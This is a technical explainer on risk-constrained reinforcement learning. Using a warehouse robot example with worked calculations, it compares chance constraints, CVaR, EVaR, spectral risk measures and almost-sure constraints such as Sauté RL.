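How often the robot may take the fast route depends on the probability of a crash relative to δ. With δ = 1%, the robot may take the fast route in 20% of episodes, and its average reward is 10.8. With δ = 2.5%, it takes the fast route half the time, as it did under the expected-cost constraint. If the designer sets δ at 5% but the true crash probability is 6%, the robot should take the fast route in only five out of six episodes.

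Suppose the route along the shelf takes 26 scraping steps instead of 25 and earns 20. Every trip on it then exceeds the limit, so the robot may use it in at most 5% of episodes. The same constraint would let the robot cross the forklift aisle in every episode.

### Is it a mistake to ignore severity?

A chance constraint treats an excess of 1 and an excess of a million alike. This matters most when the agent's choices affect how bad a failure is. Suppose the robot earns 14.1 instead of 14 if it crosses the aisle at full speed, which makes a collision 50 times as costly but no more likely. The best policy under the chance constraint always crosses at full speed.

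A similar problem arises within a single episode. Chen and colleagues note that once an episode has become unsafe, its later actions no longer affect the constraint. Under a limit of 25 unsafe steps, if a robot takes its 26th at step 300 of a 1,000-step episode, the constraint gives it no reason to be careful for the remaining 700.

Operations researchers made a broader version of this complaint decades ago. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares chance-constrained programming to stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner also pays for corrective action after a shortfall, so a larger shortfall usually costs more. It concludes that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and that there is little evidence that people apply it with the necessary care.

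The main reply is that in some problems every failure is equally bad. A spacecraft that crashes on landing is lost whether it was going slightly or much too fast. Chow and colleagues consider VaR particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a collision between a robot and an obstacle. Jang and colleagues treat all failures alike by merging them into one state that the agent can never leave. When failures are equally bad, the designer can express the requirement exactly as a limit on the probability of failure, without having to assign failure a cost.

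The reply also holds in some cases where failures differ in severity. If chance alone determines how bad a collision is, and the agent can change only how often collisions happen, then limiting their frequency also limits the average harm, and a designer who knows the typical severity can choose δ accordingly. The reply fails when the agent can make failures rarer but more severe, or can gain by making a failure worse, as the robot that crosses at full speed does. Such choices are common because more speed, force or load tends to increase both the reward and the damage.

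Designers can partly fix this by setting several limits, for example that at most 5% of episodes may cost more than 25 and at most 0.1% may cost more than 500. The robot could then take the fast route in only 2% of episodes. How far a cost exceeds the highest threshold still makes no difference, and smaller permitted probabilities take more episodes to check. Conditional value-at-risk averages the cost of the worst episodes, so designers don't have to choose thresholds. It is also a convex substitute for the chance constraint.

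## Limits on the average of the worst outcomes

A constraint on conditional value-at-risk, CVaR_β(C) ≤ d, limits the average cost of the worst fraction β of episodes. With β = 5% and d = 25, the worst 5% of episodes may cost at most 25 on average. A collision that costs 1,000,000 raises this average far more than one that costs 26, whereas a chance constraint with a limit of 25 counts both equally. CVaR is also common in finance. Banking regulations have adopted it as a standard, according to Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*.

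### Calculating VaR and CVaR

Suppose a policy has ten equally likely episode costs: six of 0, and one each of 10, 20, 30 and 100. With β = 20%, VaR is 20, because only two of the ten costs are higher. CVaR is the average of the two highest costs, 65.

Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that gives CVaR without sorting the costs:

CVaR_β(C) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/β.

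For the ten costs above, trying different values of ν gives:

| ν | Average excess over ν | Excess divided by 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 12 | 60 | 70 |
| 20 | 9 | 45 | 65 |
| 30 | 7 | 35 | 65 |
| 50 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the expression ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/β, raising ν by a small amount δ adds δ to the first term and subtracts about δP(C > ν)/β from the second. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction β of episodes cost more than ν. It stops falling at VaR, where it equals CVaR. Every other ν gives a total at least as high, so a policy that keeps the total within the limit for at least one ν also meets the CVaR limit.

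Many papers instead define CVaR as the average of the costs beyond VaR. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, state that this requires a continuous distribution. The costs of the robot that takes the fast route half the time are not continuously distributed. It crashes in 2.5% of episodes, at a cost of 1,000, so crashes make up half of its worst 5% and its CVaR is 500. Its VaR is 0. The average of all costs at or above 0, the definition in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is only 25, so a designer who used it would conclude that this robot just meets a limit of 25. The average of all costs strictly above 0 is 1,000.

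### CVaR as a reweighted average

CVaR is also the highest average cost that an imaginary opponent could produce by changing the probabilities of episodes, if it can multiply each probability by at most 1/β. With β = 20%, the opponent can raise any of the ten probabilities from 10% to at most 50%. The average cost is highest when it puts 50% on the cost of 100 and 50% on the cost of 30, which gives 65 again.

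With β = 5%, the opponent can make any outcome up to 20 times as likely. A CVaR limit therefore gives some protection if the designer has underestimated the chance of a crash. Godbout and Durand point out that the reweighting affects only events that already have some probability, so it can't account for a forklift in an aisle where the designer's model has none. A later section covers limits for environments that differ from the model.

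### How a CVaR limit implies a chance constraint

If the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes is at most 25, then at most 5% of episodes cost more than 25. If more did, every episode in the worst 5% would cost more than 25, so their average cost would also exceed 25. A CVaR limit is therefore at least as strict as the chance constraint with δ = β and the same d.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula follows from looking for a smoother version of the chance constraint. Pick some ν below d and draw a ramp that is 0 up to a cost of ν, reaches 1 at d, and keeps rising. The ramp, max(C − ν, 0)/(d − ν), is never below the indicator of a violation, so its average is at least the probability of a violation. Requiring this average to be at most β and rearranging gives

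ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/β ≤ d,

which is the CVaR limit once ν takes its best value. Unlike the indicator, the ramp has a slope, so reducing an episode's cost from 40 to 30 makes a difference even when d is 25.

The CVaR constraint is smoother than the chance constraint, and also stricter at the same limit and β. If costs beyond VaR follow an exponential distribution, a policy whose CVaR equals the limit has costs above that limit in about 37% of its worst fraction β of episodes, or 1.8% of all episodes when β = 5%. The share is much smaller if the tail consists of a few enormous costs.

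Another defect of VaR, as Chow and colleagues note, is that it isn't a "coherent" risk measure. Two robots might each crash independently in 4% of episodes. With β = 5%, each has a VaR of 0. But at least one of them crashes in 7.8% of episodes, so the VaR of their combined cost is 1,000. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of a combined cost is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs.

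### The route example with a CVaR limit

A robot that takes the fast route with probability p crashes in a fraction 0.05p of episodes. This is never more than 5%, so with β = 5% every crash is among the worst episodes, and

CVaR = 1,000 · 0.05p / 0.05 = 1,000p.

The limit of 25 allows p = 2.5%. The robot's average reward is then 10.1, compared with 12 under the average limit and 14 under the chance constraint with δ = 5%. It still crashes once in 800 episodes, and each crash has a cost 40 times the limit. In a warehouse with 100 trips a day, that is one forklift collision every eight days on average.

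The calculation works for any cost that is zero in at least 95% of episodes. CVaR is then the average cost divided by β, so a CVaR limit of 25 is the same as an average limit of 1.25. The permitted crash rate is 1.25 divided by the cost of a crash. The limit allows a crash that costs 1,000,000 once in 800,000 episodes, and no finite cost rules out crashes entirely.

CVaR does handle two cases that caused trouble earlier. When the robot could earn 14.1 instead of 14 by crossing the aisle at full speed, with collisions 50 times as costly, the chance constraint made full speed optimal. Under the CVaR limit, the robot could cross at full speed in only 0.05% of episodes, which would add 0.002 to its average reward, so it crosses at normal speed. In the second case, the route along the shelf always costs 25 and earns 12. Under the limit on average cost, this route tied with a mixture that crashes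 once in 40 episodes. The route's CVaR is exactly 25, which the CVaR limit allows, so the best policy is to scrape the shelf in every episode and never crash.

### Mixing two allowed policies

Under an average limit, tossing a coin between two allowed policies always gives another allowed policy, but under a CVaR limit it can give one that breaks the limit. Always scraping the shelf has a CVaR of 25, and so does taking the fast route in 2.5% of episodes, so a limit of 25 allows both. If the robot tosses a coin before each episode to choose between these policies, its worst 5% of episodes are a mix of crashes and scrapes with an average cost of about 37.

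Textbooks describe CVaR as convex, which can be confusing here because the convexity applies to averaging losses within each scenario. An investor who splits money equally between two portfolios averages their losses in every scenario, and the CVaR of the blend is at most the average of the two CVaRs. A coin toss between two policies doesn't average their costs within an episode, so this bound need not hold.

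The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula explains why the mixture fails. For a fixed ν, the CVaR limit is a limit on an average, so any mixture of policies that meet it also meets it. Always scraping meets the limit with ν = 25, and the occasional fast trip meets it with ν = 0, but no single ν works for the mixture. Since each fixed ν gives an ordinary CMDP, a planner can solve one for each value of ν and keep the best result.

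The duality gap need not be zero either. If the limit is 20 instead of 25, always scraping violates it. The best allowed policies scrape in 4% of episodes or take the fast route in 2%, and both earn 10.08. The Lagrangian subtracts λ(CVaR − 20) from the reward, so always taking the slow route is worth 10 + 20λ and always scraping is worth 12 − 5λ. Near the best λ, which is 0.08, no other policy does better than these two. Both are worth 11.6 at that λ, so the gap is about 1.5 units of reward.

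An agent that always used the best policy for the current λ would alternate between the two policies, scraping in four updates out of five, and its CVaR would average 20 over training. Saving all these policies and picking one at random for each episode works for limits on average cost, but here it would produce a robot that scrapes 80% of the time and has a CVaR of 25.

### Keeping track of the budget

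With ν and λ fixed, the CVaR constraint amounts to a penalty at the end of the episode of λ/β for each unit by which the total cost exceeds ν. Suppose that ν is 25 and the robot can save time by scraping along a shelf at a cost of 10. If it has no cost so far, the scrape alone incurs no penalty. If its cost so far is 20, the scrape takes the total 5 over ν and adds a penalty of 5λ/β. Here too, the best action depends on the cost so far, so the agent's state has to include it.

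*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) credits this solution to Bäuerle and Ott, who in 2011 added a number to the state that tracks the running total. Chow and colleagues start the number at ν and subtract each cost as it occurs. If costs are discounted, they also divide the number by γ at each step to keep it in the units of the current step. If the number is negative at the end, its size is the overrun. The agent needs no other information about the past. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same method to rewards, and there the search for the best starting value only has to cover the range of possible totals.

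Chow and colleagues also cite Ott's and Bäuerle's work for the claim that a CVaR-constrained problem has an optimal deterministic policy. The route example contradicts this, because the robot's only deterministic policies are always slow, which earns 10, and always fast, which breaks the limit. The claim does hold once ν and λ are fixed, because the problem is then an ordinary MDP.

The method has two practical drawbacks. The extra number usually makes the state continuous, as under a chance constraint, and the penalty comes only at the end, so the agent has little indication of which actions caused it. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, researchers often deal with this sparse signal by capping rewards by rule of thumb or designing special training schedules.

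### Plans that the agent later wants to change

CVaR is time-inconsistent, which means a plan that is best at the start of an episode may no longer look best partway through, even if nothing unforeseen has happened.

Suppose the robot's battery leaks in 10% of episodes, and the other 90% have no cost. After a leak, the robot can drive back slowly, which always costs 150, or quickly, which costs 100 nine times in ten and 500 otherwise, for an average of 140. The designer wants to minimize CVaR with β = 10%. At the start of the episode, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly the episodes with a leak, so only the average cost after a leak matters, and the quick return is better. Once the battery has leaked, the worst 10% of outcomes for the quick return are the ones that cost 500, so an agent that recalculated CVaR at that point would choose the slow return.

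Some designers accept the recalculation. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) distinguishes a static risk measure, which applies CVaR once to the total cost, from a dynamic one, which applies it at every stage. A dynamic measure makes plans consistent, but the designer no longer directly controls the worst 10% of episodes. In this example it leads to the slow return, which raises the CVaR of the total cost from 140 to 150.

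To stick to the original plan, an agent has to adjust its tail fraction as it goes. After a leak it should use a tail fraction of 100%, which means an ordinary average, because the opponent in the reweighting form made leaks ten times as likely and ten times the original 10% is 100%. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) presents a planning method based on this rule, with the current tail fraction in the state instead of the cost so far. This helps because a tail fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so a grid can cover the whole range.

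### The planning method that fails

Hau and colleagues showed that this method can return the wrong policy, however fine the grid. The rule for updating the tail fraction is correct for a fixed policy but can fail when the method also chooses the actions.

A small example with one decision shows the problem. In half of all episodes the main aisle is open, and the robot uses it at a cost of 50. In the other half the aisle is blocked, and the robot can take a detour that costs 100 or a shortcut that costs 500 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. With β = 50%:

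- Always taking the detour has a CVaR of 100, because the worst half of episodes are those with a blocked aisle.
- Always taking the shortcut has a CVaR of 95. The worst half consists of the 5% of episodes that cost 500 and 45% that cost 50.

The shortcut is therefore better, and choosing between the two at random doesn't help. In this calculation, the robot commits to a policy first and the opponent then picks the worst reweighting. The planning method reverses the order, letting the robot choose its best action for each possible reweighting. If the opponent gives blocked aisles a weight of 100%, the robot takes the shortcut, for an average cost of 50. If the weight is 10%, it takes the detour, for an average of 55. The opponent does best with a weight of 50%, where both routes average 75, so the method reports a CVaR of 75, although no policy has a CVaR below 95. Because the method also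 rates the two routes as equal, it may return the detour, which is worse.

The method exchanges a maximum and a minimum, which gives the same answer only if a saddle point exists. Hau and colleagues found that earlier papers had assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that one does, and that the error affects several later algorithms and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that track the cost so far don't have this problem. A similar method for VaR also works once some technical errors are fixed.

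Godbout and Durand traced the failure to how the method evaluates its own policies. In that evaluation, a policy that depends on the current tail fraction can change its action when the opponent changes the reweighting, as in the example, but a real robot takes only one action at each blocked aisle. They prove that the method's estimate is never worse than the policy's true CVaR and can be better. They also give an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial tail fraction. They advise training a separate policy for the tail fraction the designer wants. This gives up a major attraction of the method, which was that one calculation produced policies for every degree of caution.

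### Training with a moving threshold

Chow and colleagues avoid planning altogether and adjust ν, the policy and λ together. Their basic method runs a batch of episodes and then makes three updates:

1. Raise ν if more than a fraction β of episodes cost ν or more, and lower it if fewer do. This moves ν toward VaR.
2. Improve the policy on the task, and make the actions in episodes that cost more than ν less likely, with weight λ·(C − ν)/β.
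3. Raise λ if ν plus the average excess divided by β is above d, and lower it otherwise.

The weight on a violating episode grows with its excess, whereas the chance-constrained version weights all violating episodes equally. The step sizes make ν change fastest and λ slowest, so each quantity can settle while the slower ones barely move. The proof of convergence to a local optimum also covers this version.

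The method assumes that costs and episode lengths are bounded, but nothing else about the shape of the tail. Its errors come from sampling, since only about a fraction β of each batch contributes to the safety part of the update. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sample episodes in one experiment and a million in the other.

The first experiment used the buyer from the previous section, now with a limit of 3 on the CVaR, the average cost of the worst 5% of runs. The basic method reduced the CVaR from 4.464 to 2.000 but raised the average cost of all runs from 1.177 to 1.997. Nearly every run then cost about 2, well under the limit, which Chow and colleagues attribute to a local optimum. The actor-critic method did much better, reducing the CVaR from 3.331 to 2.208 while raising the average cost only from 1.113 to 1.343.

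These results also show that the earlier chance-constrained run was far from optimal. Any policy with a CVaR of at most 3 also meets the chance constraint, so the best chance-constrained policy has an average cost of at most 1.343. The actor-critic method with the chance constraint ended at 1.817. However, the figures aren't entirely consistent. Chow and colleagues report a VaR of 1.290 for the CVaR-constrained run. With a CVaR of 2.208, that implies an average of at most 1.336, slightly below the reported 1.343.

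In the second experiment, an agent chose which advertisements to show returning visitors to a company's website over 15 steps. A simulator trained on real data from the website modeled their responses. The limit required the worst 5% of visitors to average at least 0.12 clicks, with later clicks discounted. Both methods met it, at 0.126 and 0.137, but average clicks fell by 28% with the basic method and 56% with the actor-critic method. These losses reflect how well each method learned as well as the effect of the limit.

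### Assuming a bell curve

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, consider sampling too expensive and assume that the episode cost has a Gaussian distribution. CVaR then depends only on the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

CVaR_β = μ + σ·φ(Φ⁻¹(β))/β,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. For β = 5% this is μ + 2.06σ. One network learns to predict the cost and another its square, which together give σ. Kim and Oh derive an upper bound on the CVaR of a slightly changed policy and restrict each update to small changes, as CPO does. They then drop the part of the bound that grows with the size of the change, so the resulting limit is approximate. According to Kim and Oh, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an earlier method that combines a learned CVaR with a Lagrange multiplier, makes the same Gaussian assumption.

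A distribution with a rare, large cost is far from Gaussian. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead applies Cantelli's inequality to the mean and variance. The inequality holds for any distribution and implies that VaR with β = 5% is at most μ + 4.36σ. This bound is also the highest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and variance can have. To learn the variance, the method adds the accumulated cost to the state, much as Bäuerle and Ott did.

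For the route example, the two formulas give:

| Share of fast trips | True CVaR | Gaussian formula | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 25 | 74 | 155 |
| 50% | 500 | 347 | 706 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

The Gaussian formula overestimates CVaR when the crash rate is below about 1.2% and underestimates it above that. Under a limit of 25, it would allow only one crash in about 6,900 episodes, while the exact CVaR would allow one in 800. Under a limit of 500, it would let the robot take the fast route every time, even though the true CVaR would be 1,000. The Cantelli bound never allows a policy whose CVaR exceeds the limit, but under a limit of 25 it would allow only one crash in about 30,500 episodes.

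Kim and Oh tested TRC on simulated navigation tasks and transferred a policy to a real wheeled robot. They report that TRC achieved 1.93 times the performance of other safe methods and satisfied the constraints in all experiments. A total cost made up of many small violations may well be close to Gaussian, so good results on such tasks are weak evidence of how TRC handles rare crashes.

### Limiting the worst steps

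*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies CVaR to a quantity at each step, such as a robot's speed, instead of the total for the episode. The limit is then on the average speed over the fastest 5% of steps. When the threshold and λ are fixed, each step has its own penalty, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms work and the agent doesn't have to remember its past cost.

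The per-step version suits hazards that depend on the present moment, such as driving too fast. It doesn't distinguish bad steps spread evenly across episodes from bad steps concentrated in a few, because the policy's distribution over individual steps is the same in both cases. Damage that builds up within an episode requires the whole-episode version or the rising cost for consecutive unsafe steps described earlier.

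### Learning the whole distribution

Some newer methods train a network to predict the entire distribution of costs. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) use a network that estimates the cost at any percentile, and average its estimates over the worst β of outcomes. This removes the Gaussian assumption, but the network must still estimate the tail accurately. They prove that the error in CVaR is at most the typical (root mean square) error in the percentiles divided by √β. For β = 5%, this bound is about 4.5 times the typical error. If the percentile estimates are typically off by 5, the CVaR estimate could be off by 22, which is almost as large as the cost limit of 25.

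To use the bound, a designer must know how large the percentile errors are, and a network trained on data without crashes has no basis for predicting one. Keswani and colleagues see this danger in a later version of WCSAC, which also learns the distribution. That method adjusts λ according to the network's estimate, so if the network underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too low. Their own method adjusts λ according to the costs of the worst recent episodes, which corrects for errors about violations that have happened but not for crashes that haven't happened yet. A robot that crashes once in 800 episodes on average has no crash in 88% of its runs of 100 episodes. Their policy update also still uses the network's estimate.

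In tests on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, the method of Keswani and colleagues had the lowest cost on seven. On the task with a four-legged runner, it had a return of 3,104 and a cost of 3.6, compared with 2,846 and 10.6 for WCSAC. These costs are averages, so they don't show whether the worst episodes stayed within the limit. Each trained policy had only 30 test episodes, so the worst 5% amounts to one and a half episodes. Reducing the tail fraction lowered the average cost with little loss of return, but the smallest fraction they tried was 20%.

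In a driving simulator with a much stricter limit of 0.1, where each collision or departure from the road added 1 to the cost, every method ended above the limit. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic. If they are right, no policy could have met the limit, and a method that raises λ whenever the limit is exceeded would keep raising it indefinitely.

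## Entropic limits and limits that must hold in every episode

Under a CVaR limit, the permitted crash rate is inversely proportional to the cost of a crash. A limit on entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is far stricter because it weights large costs exponentially. An almost-sure constraint is stricter still and allows no positive probability of an episode exceeding the limit.

### Weighing large costs exponentially

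EVaR comes from Chernoff's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large cost. For any θ > 0,

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[e^{θC}]/e^{θa}.

A designer who wants this chance to be at most β can set the right-hand side equal to β and solve for a. Each θ gives a different a, and EVaR is the lowest of them:

EVaR_β(C) = the minimum over θ > 0 of ln(E[e^{θC}]/β)/θ.

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) equals the average cost when β = 100% and approaches the worst possible cost as β shrinks toward zero. Ahmadi-Javid (2012) presented it as a new coherent risk measure in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*. For a fixed θ, ln(E[e^{θC}])/θ is an older measure called the entropic risk. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) trains agents under a limit on the entropic risk to guard against errors in the model. But the value of the entropic risk depends on the units of cost, and *Risk-averse Total-reward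 MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) calls θ challenging to interpret. EVaR uses a tail fraction, β, in place of θ.

EVaR is finite only if the cost C has exponential moments, meaning that E[e^{θC}] is finite for some θ > 0. Any cost with a maximum, such as the number of unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, meets this condition, but financial losses may not. For example, if the probability of a loss above x falls like 1/x³, the mean and the CVaR are finite but EVaR is infinite, so any policy exposed to such losses violates every finite EVaR limit.

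EVaR can also be written as a worst case over distributions. It is the highest average cost under any distribution Q whose relative entropy with respect to the true cost distribution P, the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, is at most ln(1/β). Ahmadi-Javid derived this for bounded costs, and the addendum to his paper (2012) extended it to all costs whose exponential moments exist for every θ.

With β = 5%, the opponent in CVaR can make any outcome at most 20 times as likely. The opponent in EVaR can multiply a probability by any factor, provided the logarithms of the factors average at most ln 20, or about 3, under the new probabilities. Every change the CVaR opponent can make also meets this condition, so EVaR is never below CVaR.

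CVaR and EVaR hardly differ for some costs. For a Gaussian cost with β = 5%, the formulas in Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, put CVaR 2.06 standard deviations above the average and EVaR 2.45. The two differ far more when the danger is a rare, large cost.

### The route example with an entropic limit

Suppose the warehouse robot crashes with probability q, at a cost of 1,000. Then E[e^{θC}] = 1 − q + q·e^{1000θ}, and EVaR is at most 25 if, for some θ,

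q ≤ (0.05·e^{25θ} − 1)/(e^{1000θ} − 1).

The right-hand side is largest at θ ≈ 0.121, where it is about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. A million robots each making one trip per second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²³ trips, so in practice the limit bans the fast route, and the robot's average reward is 10.

The number is so small because the opponent can multiply a tiny crash probability by a huge factor while using little relative entropy. To push the average cost above 25, it has to raise the crash probability from 8.5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ to more than 2.5%, a factor of about 3 × 10⁵², whose natural logarithm is 121. Because this factor applies to only 2.5% of the opponent's episodes, the change uses about 0.025 × 121 ≈ 3 units of relative entropy.

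| Crash rate | Average cost | CVaR (5%) | EVaR (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 40 | 25 | 500 | 900 |
| 1 in 800 | 1.25 | 25 | 551 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.02 | 258 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 166 |

Choosing d for such a measure is hard. Raising the limit from 25 to 250 multiplies the permitted crash rate by about 10⁴⁸, to one crash in about 1.5 million episodes. The same change to a CVaR limit multiplies the rate by ten. Nobody knows a real crash probability to 54 decimal places, so an EVaR limit of 25 is in practice a ban on crashes, and its exact threshold has no practical meaning.

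### Mixtures of CVaRs

Spectral risk measures allow choices between the average and CVaR. Episodes are sorted from lowest to highest cost, and their costs are averaged with weights that never decrease in that order. CVaR with β = 5% is the special case with weight 0 on the lowest-cost 95% of episodes and weight 20 on the rest. If the weights rise in several steps, the measure is a weighted average of CVaRs with different tail fractions.

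*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) lists a mixture of the average and a single CVaR among its examples. With equal weights, β = 5% and a limit of 25, this mixture permits the warehouse robot one crash in 420 episodes. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) includes a measure whose weights rise as a power of the episode's rank. At the paper's risk level of 95%, this measure equals the average cost of the worst of 20 independent episodes, which is easy to explain to a safety officer. It permits one crash in about 790 episodes, nearly the same rate as under CVaR.

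If the largest weight is 20, a spectral limit of 25 always permits at least one crash in 800 episodes, because each crash adds at most 20 times its contribution to the expected cost. Mixtures let a designer choose how much the milder episodes count, but the permitted crash rate still falls only in inverse proportion to the cost of a crash.

Kim and colleagues train under such limits by approximating the weights with a step function. Each step has its own threshold, like ν in the CVaR formula. They train a policy for fixed thresholds while learning which thresholds allow the highest return. They prove that this reaches an optimal policy when there are finitely many states (including the cost so far) and actions, and some policy stays strictly below the limits. Earlier methods, including that of Chow and colleagues for CVaR, guaranteed only a local optimum.

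### A limit on every episode

An almost-sure constraint requires P(C ≤ d) = 1. In the route example, any use of the fast route violates this constraint, so the robot always takes the slow route. If the route along the shelf is available, the robot scrapes the shelf in every episode, as it does under the CVaR limit.

Whether a policy satisfies a limit that must hold in every episode depends only on which costs are possible. A crash with probability 5% and one with probability 10⁻⁶⁰ both violate it. Such a limit suits costs the agent controls completely, such as the total dose of a drug or the energy it draws from a battery.

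*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) limits the total damage with probability one and adds the amount of damage still allowed to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) does the same for damage that comes in single units. When no more damage is allowed, one more unsafe step violates the limit.

### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned this idea into a general training method. ("Sauté" stands for "safety augmented".) They describe the task as minimizing a task cost, which plays the role of a negative reward, and change the environment as follows:

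1. Add a number z, the remaining budget, to the state. It starts at d.
2. After each step, subtract that step's safety cost from z and divide by the discount factor for safety costs.
3. While z is zero or more, charge the ordinary task cost. Once z is negative, charge a penalty n at every step instead.
4. Train an agent in the changed environment with any standard method.

Sauté RL tracks z, the safety budget left in an episode, which starts at the limit. Safety costs are never negative, so once z falls below zero it stays there, and an episode is within the limit exactly when z ends at zero or above. Chow and colleagues tracked a similar number for CVaR, but theirs did not start at the limit. Sauté RL also has no multiplier to train.

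In the earlier two-trip example, z is 5 after one shortcut, so the robot can tell that another would exceed its budget. Sootla and colleagues tested how much this information matters by removing z while keeping the penalty. When balancing a double pendulum, the agent then left much of its budget unused and did much worse. Removing z made little difference on a simpler pendulum task, because every episode started from nearly the same position and used the budget in much the same way.

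Because the budget is part of the state, one policy can also serve many limits. Sootla and colleagues trained agents with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, then chose the budget at test time.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theory concerns what happens as n grows, and it rests on three assumptions:

- The task cost, including the penalty, is bounded, never negative and lower semicontinuous. This allows the jump at z = 0, as long as the cost at the jump itself takes the lower value.
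- The set of actions is compact (for ordinary controls, closed and bounded).
- The transitions are weakly continuous, so a small change in the state or action changes the distribution of next states only slightly.

For every finite n, the problem is then an ordinary MDP, and some optimal policy depends only on the state and the remaining budget. As n increases, the lowest achievable average task cost rises steadily toward its value under an infinite penalty. A separate theorem shows that if an optimal policy for the infinite-penalty problem has a finite average cost, it is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint. Any positive chance of an infinite penalty makes the average infinite, so a policy with a finite average almost surely stays within the limit.

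The result shows only that the optimal cost converges, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings the best policy for a large n may not approximate the almost surely safe one.

### Why a finite penalty gives less

Training requires a finite penalty, which lets the agent trade violations against reward. Suppose the warehouse robot receives a single penalty of n after a crash. The fast route is then worth 14 − 0.05n, which is less than the slow route's 10 if n is more than 80, so a penalty of 81 keeps the robot on the slow route. But if the fast route led to a crash only once in a million trips, n would have to exceed four million. For any fixed n, the agent accepts a risk whenever the extra reward is greater than n times the added probability of a violation.

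Discounting weakens the penalty further. With n = 200 and a discount factor of 0.99, if the budget runs out 1,000 steps from now, the discounted sum of all penalties from then on is less than one unit today. An agent might therefore use up its budget early for a small gain, even if this makes a violation certain much later.

On the double pendulum, increasing n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of test episodes that exceeded the limit, but some violations returned at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary task cost was only between 0 and 1 per step.

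The Sauté RL paper describes its trained agents on the simpler pendulum task as safe with probability one because no test episode exceeded the limit. Five policies were tested on 100 episodes each. Even if all 500 episodes had come from one policy, seeing no violations would be compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.6%. Sauté RL also doesn't prevent violations during training. A follow-up method, Simmer, addresses this by changing the budget as training proceeds, according to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026).

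### When no policy is completely safe

An agent can be certain to break the limit while it still has budget left. For example, a robot with a budget of 5 in the middle of a hazard that takes ten steps to leave will exceed its budget no matter what it does. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore works with the set of state-budget pairs from which the agent can still stay within budget. Finding such pairs can be difficult. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* cites hardness results by McMahan and Zhu (2024) for limits that must hold at every step with probability one.

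A more basic objection is that there may be no policy that meets the almost-sure limit. Suppose the slow route also has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. Every policy then violates the limit and has an infinite average cost, so Sauté RL's theorem no longer applies. Under an infinite penalty, the two routes are equally bad, although the fast one leads to 50,000 times as many crashes. A finite penalty can separate them. With n = 200, the slow route is worth 9.9998 and the fast route 4.

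In many standard models of real machines, a controller generally cannot keep the machine in its safe region forever. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, study systems disturbed by Gaussian noise. This noise has no maximum, so a large enough disturbance can push a robot out of its safe region from anywhere.

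A 2021 paper proposed a condition under which a controlled system with random disturbances would stay safe with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a counterexample, explains the flaw in the proof and derives a corrected condition. Whether the guarantee holds depends on how fast the controller's push back toward safety grows relative to the noise near the edge of the safe region. A real motor has a maximum force, so the required push may not be achievable.

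An alternative to requiring safety in every episode is to allow a small probability of failure over a stated period. Fushimi and colleagues require the probability of leaving the safe region within K steps to be at most ε. Their method gives each state a nonnegative danger score and chooses actions so that the expected score at the next step is no higher than the current score. By Ville's inequality, if the score starts at 0.01 and every unsafe state has a score above 1, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%.

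Such bounds weaken as the period grows. Fushimi and colleagues set out to improve one that assumes the robot keeps, on average, at least a fraction α of its safety margin at each step. If the robot starts with the largest possible margin and α = 0.9999, its chance of leaving the safe region is at most 9.5% over 1,000 steps. Over 100,000 steps the bound is close to 100%, so it guarantees almost nothing. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* also takes a probabilistic approach, treating a bound on the probability of exceeding the limit as the natural hard constraint.

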